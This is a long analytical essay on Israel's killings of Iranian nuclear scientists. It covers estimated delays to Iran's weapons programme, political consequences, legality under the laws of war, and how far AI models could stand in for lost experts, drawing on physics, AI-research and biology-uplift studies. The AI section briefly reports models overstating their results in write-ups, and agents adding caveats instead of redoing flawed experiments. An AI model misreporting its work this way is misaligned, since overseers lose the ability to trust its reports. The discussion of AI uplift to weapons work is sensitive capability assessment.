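The sources and outside analysts offered explanations mostly about targets and uranium. American strikes in 2026 had concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs. If the agencies think that getting at this uranium and enriching it further would take most of the nine months to a year, the loss of several more specialists might slow weaponization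 without lengthening the total.

The range is also too wide to show a small delay. Its ends are three months apart, so a death that delayed Iran by six weeks could easily leave the range unchanged.

The agencies were estimating how long Iran would need if it decided to build a bomb, so the estimate should shrink if Iran is rebuilding, but not merely because time passes. Iran seems to have done at least some rebuilding between the two wars. The Jerusalem Post reports that Min Zadai, the complex Israel hit in March 2026, may have played a key role in Iran's attempts to recover weapons capabilities it lost in June. An unchanged estimate could therefore mean that the new attacks had no effect, or that they cancelled out nine months of recovery.

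The figure implies that American analysts, who have access to much more intelligence than outsiders, did not think Iran had lost anyone in 2026 who was essential to building a weapon in about a year.

The Institute for Science and International Security's analysis of satellite images found that the 2026 attacks prioritized weaponization sites over enrichment sites, while Reuters' sources said the campaign focused on conventional targets. Both can be true, because nuclear targets could make up a small share of all the strikes even if most of that share went to weaponization. Israel carried out most of the strikes on nuclear targets. If the institute is right, the nuclear strikes fell mainly on weaponization, where an estimate based mostly on uranium would be least likely to show the damage.

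### A year, or several years?

The Institute for Science and International Security has been the strongest critic of the American estimate. In July 2025 it gave no length for the delay but thought recovery could be slow, partly because of the number of deaths. Israel had also destroyed or badly damaged weaponization sites, probably along with sensitive equipment and data, so replacements would have less to learn from. In the institute's discussion *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025), Sarah Burkhard said that a heated argument over Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, had somewhat overshadowed this destruction of knowledge.

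By May 2026 the institute was more specific. According to Vilches Arguello, it judged that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built a weapon in less than six months, with a high probability of success, but that the technical odds of success were now low even over one to two years. The institute counted at least six nuclear-related sites destroyed by the 2026 strikes, plus three possible ones, and argued that an unchanged American estimate was inconsistent with so much visible damage.

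The two sides are closer than this suggests, and they roughly agree about the position before the war. Iran International's *Top nuclear expert rejects claim Iran emerged stronger from war* (2026) reports that in June 2026 David Albright, the institute's founder, estimated that Iran would need at least a year to try to build a weapon. The American estimate is nine months to a year. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and he thinks an attempt would be much less certain to succeed.

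A lower chance of success can mean a long delay. In another invented example, suppose each attempt takes a year and a team that fails tries again. With a 90% chance of success each time, the team would need a little over a year on average. With a one-in-three chance, it would need three years. Real teams learn from failure, so three years is probably too high, but a team first has to find out that it has failed, which could be difficult for Iran without a nuclear test. So an American analyst who says "about a year" and an Israeli who says "several years" might largely agree about Iran's abilities.

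Albright's lower odds are harder to weigh. Satellite images can show a ruined laboratory, but they can't show whether its staff were inside or whether somebody else knows how to do their work. The institute bases its view of the people largely on biographies, academic papers and the stolen archive. These sources are good evidence that the dead were experienced, but they provide much less information about the skills of the people who are still alive.

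Israeli officials have claimed longer delays. Zarka said in June 2025 that the loss of "the whole group" had thrown the programme back "by quite a number of years", because these men had everything in their heads. He also thought the killings would make it "almost" impossible for Iran to build weapons from whatever survived the bombing. A year later the Israeli journalist Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put the total delay from the killings and the bombing at three to five years. He had spoken to anonymous intelligence, military and nuclear experts.

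Zarka's claim that the killings deprived Iran of expertise for years is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's statement in March 2026 that scientists at Min Zadai were developing weapons components. If they were, Iran had a working team less than nine months after it supposedly lost all the people who mattered. The team may have been slow or inexperienced, or the military may have exaggerated the team's work.

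Other experienced Israelis are less confident than the ambassador. Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, told Cohen (2026), in *The threat from Isfahan*, that the military damage might delay Iran by no more than another two or three years. He said Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge", after two wars in which Israel had tried to kill such personnel. At a conference in July 2026, Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli security official, likewise said Iran still had technical expertise, along with its uranium and surviving centrifuges. Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026) quotes his conclusion that destroying any one component would not make the programme disappear. Neither man explained how he had judged the survivors' expertise, and both may have been thinking of enrichment as much as weapons work.

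Fitzpatrick expected Iran to recover because blueprints survive and the next generation of doctoral students will be able to work out the rest. He said the substitutes would be "maybe the next league down" but would get the job done eventually. That is plausible, although "eventually" could mean almost any length of time, including Zarka's number of years. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based analyst, thought the material was what counted, since the rest is reasonably well known. If he is right, killing weapons specialists was never likely to gain much time.

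Grajewski told CNN in early April 2026 that if the war stopped, Iran could in theory build a weapon within one to two years in a rapid effort. She thought its uranium and accumulated technical knowledge would be enough for a simplified bomb, and that the rest was a matter of political will. Her range is longer than the American one, so she is not dismissing the damage. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations took a similar view in August, saying the capability was "largely still there". Iran's delegation told the IAEA's board in September that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities, according to Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026), though Iran would want its enemies to believe this whether or not it was true.

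CSIS attributes the gap between American and Israeli assessments to differences in doctrine, assumptions and tolerance of risk. The forecasters may also have different weapons in mind. Grajewski's simplified bomb would require less of the lost expertise than a compact missile warhead. American intelligence agencies believe that Mojtaba Khamenei, the new supreme leader, has little interest in a crude device and wants a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026). Much of that intelligence dates from before the war, and when Ynet published its article in late July, he had not appeared in public since he was wounded in February. If the intelligence is still accurate, the killings could delay the weapon he wants considerably longer than the one Grajewski describes.

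For a crude device, the American figures seem the best guide to the delay from June 2025. The killings probably account for at most nine months of that delay, and perhaps very little of it. The delay could be longer if the survivors are as inexperienced as Albright thinks, but so far the evidence for that is mostly about the people who died.

### Frightened recruits and guarded survivors

Fear could delay Iran well beyond the time needed to train replacements. Zarka said that people asked to join a future weapons programme in Iran would "think twice about it", and Podvig suspected that the purpose was to scare people away. Both were describing what Israel hoped for, and nobody seems to have published figures for how many Iranian scientists have refused weapons work, resigned or defected since June 2025. Iran would keep any such figures secret.

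The little indirect evidence suggests that fear had not driven everyone out of the programme by early 2026. SPND still had a chairman and a head of research, whom Israel killed, and if the Israeli account of Min Zadai is right, scientists were still willing to work on weapons components. Abbasi-Davani survived an attempt on his life and many years later, in 2025, was still willing to build nuclear weapons. He was unusually committed, but a small secret project can choose recruits for their commitment.

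The 2026 killings may have frightened younger people more. A recent graduate in 2025 could reasonably have thought himself too junior to be a target. That became harder to believe after the death of Kia, who had no known senior post, and the reports that Israel was also targeting possible replacements. Any effect on recruitment would take several years to appear, because students who avoid the subject now would not have been ready for weapons work before then.

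There is slightly better evidence that survivors went into hiding, in guarded villas and away from their students, but it doesn't show how much time was lost. SPND's current and former chairmen died in February 2026 in strikes on places where senior defence officials had gathered. That must have made meetings look dangerous as well, and specialists who can't easily meet will work more slowly.

The effect of living in hiding also depends on slack. Suppose the survivors lose a quarter of their working time to it. Eight months of weaponization work would then take almost eleven. Even if Israel never killed another scientist, this would delay the bomb by nearly three months if Iran already had the fissile material, but not at all if the material were still a year away.

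## What were the political costs, and were the killings lawful?

The killings may also have changed Iranian leaders' decisions. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020, parliament passed a law that required far more enrichment and threatened to cut back inspections. Lawmakers had started on the bill before he died, so the law may not have been a response to the killing, despite its timing.

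### The law of December 2020

The National Iranian American Council published the law in English as *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*. The law ordered the Atomic Energy Organization to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year and to install at least 1,000 advanced centrifuges within three months. Before the law, Iran had been enriching to about 4.5%, slightly above the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement, according to USIP's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*. If the other parties to the nuclear agreement did not restore Iran's banking and oil trade within two months, the government had to stop all inspections beyond those in Iran's basic safeguards agreement. Officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

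Lawmakers introduced the bill in early November, choosing the day Iran marks the 1979 takeover of the US embassy, according to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*. They gave it "single-urgency" status, which meant they should have considered it within two weeks, but it had not passed when Fakhrizadeh died on 27 November. Two days later they raised it to "double urgency" by 232 votes out of 246, according to Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). Parliament passed it on 1 December, and the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation, approved a modified version the next day.

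The killing probably got the bill passed sooner, but did not create it. The bill might have passed anyway, because hard-liners controlled parliament and were angry about sanctions. The law's text is about sanctions and never mentions Fakhrizadeh. Iran's explanation to the IAEA also starts from the promises that each side made in 2015, but Iran would have wanted to present the law as a response to a broken agreement whatever its real motive.

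President Hassan Rouhani, who wanted to revive the agreement, opposed the bill and warned against overreacting to the killing. Iran International's *Iran Parliament Passes Bill To Escalate Nuclear Standoff* quotes him telling lawmakers not to "take the bait". His government was slow to carry out the law, and the head of the Atomic Energy Organization complained that it provided no funding (Esfandiari, 2020, *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law*). But by mid-January Iran was enriching uranium to 20% again, as Press TV (2021) reported. The killing deprived Iran of a weapons specialist, but if it did tip the balance against Rouhani, it also brought Iran closer to having the material for a bomb.

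Some analysts thought political damage was the purpose. Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, argued that the killing was meant less to stop a bomb than to embarrass Iran's government and keep it from negotiating with Joe Biden, the incoming US president. The law would have served that aim, since its two-month deadline expired soon after Biden took office. But the timing also fits the possibility that Israel took its first good opportunity to kill a man it had wanted dead for years.

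Iran's parliament reacted again after June 2025 by suspending cooperation with the IAEA and introducing laws that widened the definition of espionage, according to Iran International. The effect of the killings is even harder to isolate here, because Israel and the United States had just bombed enrichment plants that the agency inspected. Parliament would very likely have suspended cooperation even if every scientist had survived.

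### The dispute over names

By 2011 Iran was already accusing the IAEA of helping the assassins. That November its envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to the agency's head that releasing scientists' names had made them targets for Israel and for American intelligence (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011, *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*). He was complaining about a report published that month, but three of the four scientists killed between 2010 and 2012 were already dead, so the report can't have exposed them. After 2018 Israel also had the stolen archive, which named many more people than the IAEA's public reports did.

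Still, the accusation gave Iran a reason to refuse interviews. That same year, Iran told inspectors they could not question Asghar Hashemitabar, whom Israel killed in 2025. Iran may have wanted to protect him or to hide what he knew, and an inspector can't easily tell which. Such refusals hurt any government that wants to know what Iran's scientists are doing, because interviews are one of the few ways to find out without spying.

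### Scientific contacts, and the lack of alternatives

In a 2015 article summarised in Stanford FSI's *Hecker & Milani*, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, called threats against scientists morally indefensible. They also argued that the killings make nuclear war harder to prevent, because they target experts whose cooperation with foreigners is needed to deal with nuclear dangers.

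The programmes that paid former Soviet weapons scientists lend this some support, since foreigners could work directly with the people whose skills worried them, but both governments had agreed to that. Hecker and Milani point out that Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned its own nuclear scientists, so the contacts they want to protect were limited even without the assassinations. SPND's secret specialists were probably the least likely to have such contacts. The killings could still do harm by frightening reactor physicists and other civilian researchers away from foreign colleagues. By July 2025 Hecker and Milani were putting much of the blame for the diplomatic failure on Iran's leaders. In *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, they urged Iran to give up enrichment, which is compatible with opposing the killings.

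An opinion article in Physics World raises the concern that if killing scientists pre-emptively becomes normal, a rival could also target AI researchers in Silicon Valley or geneticists in Berlin. Fear of retaliation would deter many states, but it protects scientists in strong countries much better than those in weak ones.

Defenders of the killings reply that the alternatives are worse. In The Jewish Press (2013), Louis René Beres endorsed the legal scholar Amos Guiora's argument that killing a few critical people is better than a war that kills thousands. Beres thought this was especially true if the aim was only to postpone an Iranian bomb. Tobey did not make this moral case in his 2012 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*. He described such attacks as acts of desperation, and predicted that a state that saw no military or diplomatic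 answer to a threat to its existence would probably disregard law and ethics.

This argument is only persuasive if the killings take the place of a war. They may have done so between 2010 and 2012, though the 2015 agreement, reached during a pause in the killings, suggests that diplomacy also had some chance of success. In 2025 and 2026 Israel killed scientists as part of a war, so it cannot defend those killings as a way to avoid one. It would have to argue that they made the war more effective or another war less likely, which depends on how much they delayed the nuclear program.

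### Knowledge crossing borders

Some of the expertise Iran lost might be available abroad. *The Covert Trip by Iranian Nuclear Experts to Russia* (Johnson and Seddon, 2025), a Financial Times investigation based on documents, reports that in August 2024 a delegation that included scientists linked to SPND visited Russian companies that make technology with both civilian and military uses. The delegates travelled on diplomatic service passports, some with consecutive numbers, and posed as employees of a small consulting firm. *Iranian Nuclear Experts Held Second Covert Meeting With Russian Weapons Institute*, by the same reporters, describes a November 2024 visit to a Russian laser company by four researchers from universities with defence links, who also posed as the firm's employees.

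Neither trip can have been a response to the mass killings, which began seven months after the second trip. Fakhrizadeh's death might have made foreign help more useful, but Iran had been looking for it since at least the 1990s. The visits show that SPND already had contacts in Russia whom it could ask for help after June 2025, but not that Russia would be willing to replace Iran's dead weapons specialists.

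Expertise could also leave Iran. The American radio station WWBL reports fears that if the government became unstable, it would lose control of its uranium and its nuclear expertise would spread. Scientists who were unpaid or targeted might then sell their skills, as American officials feared Soviet scientists would in the 1990s. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told the station that the risk of nuclear terrorism or of material reaching the black market was low for now. A group without a state would struggle to get enriched uranium and probably could not enrich it to weapons grade. A government with its own enrichment plants would be a more plausible employer. The killings could push scientists to leave, but Israel might find an Iranian weapons specialist more easily abroad.

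### Before June 2025: was there a war?

Whether a killing was lawful depends first on whether it took place in an armed conflict. Outside one, human rights law generally allows a state to use lethal force only when necessary to stop an imminent threat to life. Rezaeinejad was not an imminent threat to anyone when gunmen shot him outside his home, whatever he was researching. Such killings are also murder under local law, and a state that sends agents to carry them out violates the other country's sovereignty. In *Assassination* (2014), the political theorist Tamar Meisels accepts that scientists are legally civilians, protected in peace and war, but she thinks some weapons scientists may be morally liable to attack.

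Under these rules, the killings of 2010 to 2012 were almost certainly unlawful. Israel could avoid that conclusion only by showing that it was already at war with Iran. In *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026), a legal defence of the June 2025 attacks, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that an armed conflict with Iran had been going on for years. It cites an armed Iranian drone that Israel intercepted in 2018 and exchanges of fire in Syria in 2018 and 2019, among other examples. These incidents might help to justify killing Fakhrizadeh in 2020, but they happened years after the last of the four earlier killings, in January 2012. The ministry also cites attacks by groups that Iran supports, but whether supporting such groups amounts to a war between the two states is much more contested. Even in a war, it is unlawful to kill an enemy by pretending to be a harmless civilian, which the attackers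 on motorcycles may well have done.

Fakhrizadeh's case is different because of his rank. Richard Kemp, a former British army officer, defended the killing by arguing that Fakhrizadeh was a brigadier general in the Revolutionary Guards and not a civilian, according to Tikvah's *The Moral and Legal Case for Killing an Iranian Nuclear Scientist* (2020). The international lawyer Richard Falk replied to such defences in Transcend's *Fakhrizadeh Assassination Not Justifiable*, saying that no acceptable theory of the use of force could justify the killing. Kemp is right that rank matters, but only if there was a war, because a general can be attacked as a soldier in wartime but his rank gives a foreign state no right to kill him in peacetime.

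### When a scientist becomes a target

The law of armed conflict clearly applied to the wars of 2025 and 2026, starting with the first strikes. It binds both sides equally, so a killing could be lawful even if starting the war was not. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 war argues that the American and Israeli attack violated the UN Charter, but treats that as a separate question from who could lawfully be targeted.

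Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, explains the rules on attacking scientists in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The law allows attacks on members of the armed forces at any time, at work or asleep, unless they have surrendered or are out of action. Their duties do not matter, so a physicist in uniform has no more protection than an infantryman. Civilians are protected except while they take a "direct part in hostilities".

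Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an act counts as direct participation in hostilities only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects. It must be designed to do so in support of one side. And it must cause the harm directly.

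Schmitt thinks that building a nuclear weapon easily meets the requirement of harm, because an enemy who merely possesses one would force the other side to fight more cautiously. The requirement of design excludes scientists whose general research happens to be useful and those who do not know what their work is for. A scientist forced to work on a bomb would still meet it.

Most of the disagreement is about directness. The ICRC requires the harm to follow in a single causal step and says work such as scientific research and weapons design normally does not qualify. Its experts agreed that workers in a munitions factory stay protected. But a footnote records doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, whose expertise might be of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value" to the outcome. Schmitt, who took part in the discussions, remembers fairly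 wide support for treating such cases differently. He would ask whether the person's function is indispensable to making force possible.

Israel's case seems to rest on that footnote. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that some of the scientists it killed belonged to the armed forces. It treats those who worked for SPND separately, as people directly participating in hostilities, which implies that Israel did not consider them soldiers. The ministry says they were using exceptional, necessary expertise to get nuclear weapons deployed against Israel. It doesn't name the members of either group, so outsiders can't check which rule it applied to whom.

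International law researchers Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann reject this in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). They accept that Fakhrizadeh was or may have been a member of the armed forces, but found no confirmation that the scientists killed in June 2025 were. They therefore treat those scientists as civilians and conclude that any deliberate killing of them was a war crime. They call the expert consensus against targeting scientists overwhelming, a stronger description than Schmitt's of the same meetings. In *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, also called the deaths unlawful killings. The Iranian jurist Zarneshan objects that Israel's reading of direct participation is too broad and one-sided, and notes that the IAEA had no conclusive evidence that Iran had diverted material to weapons.

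Schmitt leaned towards finding the attacks lawful, but he said he did not have enough facts. For the sake of analysis, he also assumed that the men were important to the rapid development of a bomb. His conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Mossad and the CIA agreed that Iran had not started to build a bomb. If they were right, other people still had to make several decisions before the scientists' work could harm Israel. Israel's case would be strongest for the SPND researchers looking for a faster route to a weapon and weakest for the university professors with only thin public links to weapons work.

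Timing also matters, because a civilian can be attacked only while participating in hostilities, although lawyers disagree about how long participation lasts. Just Security's experts say that former political leaders cannot be attacked for what they used to do, nor future leaders for what they might do. The same reasoning should protect a retired weapons scientist. Abbasi-Davani said he would build a bomb if asked, which shows that he was willing to build one but not that he was doing so. This reasoning would also rule out killing students or junior staff because they might one day replace the dead, as an Israeli source seemed to describe in 2026.

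Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press, in the report carried by Arab News, that the scientists were legitimate targets because they were helping a "rogue regime" that calls for Israel's elimination to develop the weapons to achieve it. He also said that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the scientists of the Manhattan Project. That is probably true, but it doesn't make such killings lawful. The same rules apply to both sides, so Iran's hostility to Israel cannot by itself make a civilian a lawful target. A rule that allowed Israel to kill Iranian weapons designers would also allow Iran to kill Israeli and American ones in a war.

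David's earlier defence of targeted killing, in *Israel's Policy of Targeted Killing*, was narrower. It concerned Palestinian militants and covered combatants identified by a formal, open process. Israel has not described such a process for choosing the scientists. Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law at Emory University, declined to judge the killings in 2025 because outsiders did not know enough about what the scientists did or what Israeli intelligence knew.

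### Families and neighbours

Even if a scientist was a lawful target, his family and neighbours were not. An attacker must not strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. The scientist's own death does not count as civilian harm if he is a lawful target. If he is a protected civilian, deliberately targeting him is unlawful even if nobody else is hurt.

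Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, so the death toll alone does not settle it. The strike that missed Seddighi Saber and killed his 17-year-old son might have been lawful if Israel had good reason to believe that the father was at home and a lawful target. But Israel had studied the targets' homes down to the individual flat and struck in the early hours, when families were likely to be asleep, so planners must have expected civilian deaths like those in Tehranchi's building.

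Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Israeli forces chose weapons and timing to protect civilians, such as by striking weapons factories at night, when fewer people would be there. But more people are in a block of flats at night. The ministry also says that the forces gave warnings when circumstances allowed. Warning Tehranchi's neighbours would have warned Tehranchi too, and the law does not require a warning in that situation. But Israel would still have to show that it could not have killed him somewhere with fewer people around, as it had killed earlier scientists on their way to work. The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said that the deaths of dozens of people in an apartment complex, and the reported lack of effective warnings, raised serious concerns.

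There is no formula for how many neighbours' deaths would be excessive. A commander who reasonably believed that killing one man would delay an Iranian bomb by years could accept more civilian deaths than one who expected a delay of a few weeks. Israel also argues that military advantage can be judged for an attack as a whole, which would let it count the benefit of killing a group of specialists instead of one. Its legal defence therefore depends partly on its forecast that the survivors could not easily replace the dead.

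## How much of a lost expert's work could AI do?

Whether Iran's surviving nuclear scientists can replace those who were killed may now depend partly on how much of the lost work AI can do. A senior scientist's work has roughly five parts: recalling published science, calculating and programming, judging puzzling results, hands-on skill, and leading people. AI is much better at recall, calculation and programming than at the other three parts, at least in open civilian science. A realistic test on weapons work would have to be secret, so outsiders have to rely on evidence from physics, AI research and biology.

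### Recalling published science

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as to search the web or write and run programs. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without. The two best agents each solved 46 of the 50 without web search, and no agent's score differed by more than five problems between the two attempts.

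Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. For one of them, a human would have to look up an earlier paper just to understand the notation. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

If a dead expert was useful mainly because he knew the literature, AI could replace him quite well. But experts also remember things that nobody published. A model can't describe what the Amad Plan's scientists tried in 2002 unless somebody gives it the records. Governments also classify much of the science closest to weapons, so models have probably been trained on less of it than of ordinary physics.

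An AI can also remember the right paper but use it incorrectly. Two of the weaker agents took formulas from a relevant paper about five dimensions and failed to adapt them to the four dimensions in the question. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, one of the two best agents, used starting values from a related paper instead of those the question specified, but only when it could search the web. A specialist would probably spot errors like these, but the person most likely to fill in for a dead specialist is a colleague from a neighbouring field, who might not.

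### Calculating and programming

With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, for an average of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in adjacent specialities considerably longer. Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong, but the experts who had supplied those problems checked again and found that the errors were in their own solutions.

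The difference between experts and specialists in neighbouring fields matters most for a team that has lost someone. The surviving members usually know the general subject but not all of the dead person's methods. For calculations in openly published physics, they could now get an answer from an AI agent instead of spending days or weeks learning those methods.

But Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. Somebody had already stated each question precisely and knew it had an answer. In a real project, someone first has to work out what to calculate.

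The only problem Astra failed to solve showed a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have slightly imprecise data and must find the physics behind them. One failure proves little, but of the 50 problems, this one is closest to the work a programme needs a senior scientist to do.

Models score lower on other tests. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics, and the models got between 49% and 68% of the problems entirely right. On problems that changed the theoretical conditions, scores without tools ranged from 19% to 74%. Tools helped most of the models complete more of these problems, but the models still made conceptual errors and left out arguments.

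Grading may explain part of the difference. Chandra and colleagues checked only the final answer, while Zhang and colleagues also scored the steps, so an agent that reached the right number through a faulty argument would do better on the first test. Low scores can also reflect bad tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found that some of the evaluations were broken and that the best models were close to the maximum score.

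For many purposes a correct number is enough, however the agent got it. A number alone is less satisfactory for a programme that can't check it against an experiment, because its staff can then inspect only the agent's argument.

Most of the evidence on programming comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. It has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, so any judgement about what AI can't program may soon be out of date.

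METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons are based on comparison with a skilled person who has little or no background in the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do three days of a particular expert's work. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code and tacit knowledge. A team that lost its main programmer could use AI to write new code and probably to understand much of his old code. But if he never wrote down why he had avoided an obvious method, the team still would not know the reason.

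### Judging puzzling results

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who needed judgement to decide when to trust the results of their computer programs. AI has improved less at this kind of work, or at least researchers have found less evidence of improvement.

The closest study of this question is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days to answer each one, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

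The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors still clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to those the humans had taken, but dismissed them after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again.

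Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. But a second run of one project with a different company's model had nearly all the same problems, so the failure was probably not specific to one model. Newer models have come out since, and some may do better.

In another test, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

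Both tests set a higher standard than a weapons programme would need. Other countries solved the main problems of building a bomb decades ago, so Iran's scientists would be recovering existing solutions rather than publishing original work. An AI that can't invent new techniques might still be useful for that.

Its mistakes in interpreting evidence are more relevant. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, and the simulations' results come mostly from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, if a measurement comes out too low, the theory may be wrong or the instrument may be faulty, and a good experiment would give different results in the two cases. When something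 goes wrong, much of what an experienced scientist contributes is knowing which experiment to run next.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's latest tests asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, but this is much harder when an answer takes months to confirm or experts disagree about it.

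All of these tests gave the AI most or all of the job, whereas a surviving scientist could use AI and keep the final judgement for himself. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the papers and carrying on. A competent person reading the same criticisms might have stopped and redone the experiment. So AI may help someone who already has fairly good judgement, but a team without such a person could easily accept a wrong explanation that is stated confidently.

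### Hands-on skill

There is little public evidence on whether AI helps people learn hands-on nuclear skills. Biologists have studied the question in their own field because they worry that AI could help amateurs misuse biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks in a real laboratory without a human teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure of success was completing a core sequence of three of the tasks.

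| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Almost nobody in either group completed the core sequence, and AI made no significant difference. AI seems to have helped a little with individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, and its members who completed the cell-growing task finished about six days earlier on average. When all participants are counted, the advantage on that task could be due to chance. It was statistically significant among regular attenders, but comparing only the people who stayed is less reliable than comparing everyone.

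Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. AI users also got further before they failed, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the sequence. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore does not prove that AI cannot teach hands-on skill, although a very large benefit from the models of 2025 looks unlikely.

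Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the cell-growing task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. With better training, participants might have got more from the AI.

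Growing cells was also easier than the experts had expected, even without AI. Biologists had assumed that people needed a mentor to learn it, because it depends on clean technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, but more than half of the internet-only group learned it. Some of the knowledge that experts call tacit may just not have been filmed before.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for RAND, an American research organisation, take that idea much further. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical work. From that case and earlier efforts to document biological procedures, they identify what makes such projects succeed and argue that a language model can put it into words. They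 report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance on a demanding laboratory procedure. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise expects AI to substitute for some tacit knowledge that used to take decades to acquire.

Their argument shows that models can describe more of a procedure than sceptics had assumed, but not that a reader can then carry it out. Hong and colleagues tested that step with newer models, and most participants failed. But a determined person working for a year might manage what a paid volunteer could not in eight weeks of four-hour sessions. The Norwegian case supports that view, but the man succeeded before these models existed, so it is poor evidence about what AI adds.

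Biology is an imperfect guide to nuclear work, and the differences could lead the trial to overstate or understate AI's help. The participants were mostly undergraduates working alone, while Iran's survivors include trained engineers with colleagues to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with more knowledge can better judge an AI's answers and ask it the right questions, so the trial may understate how much AI would help Iran's engineers.

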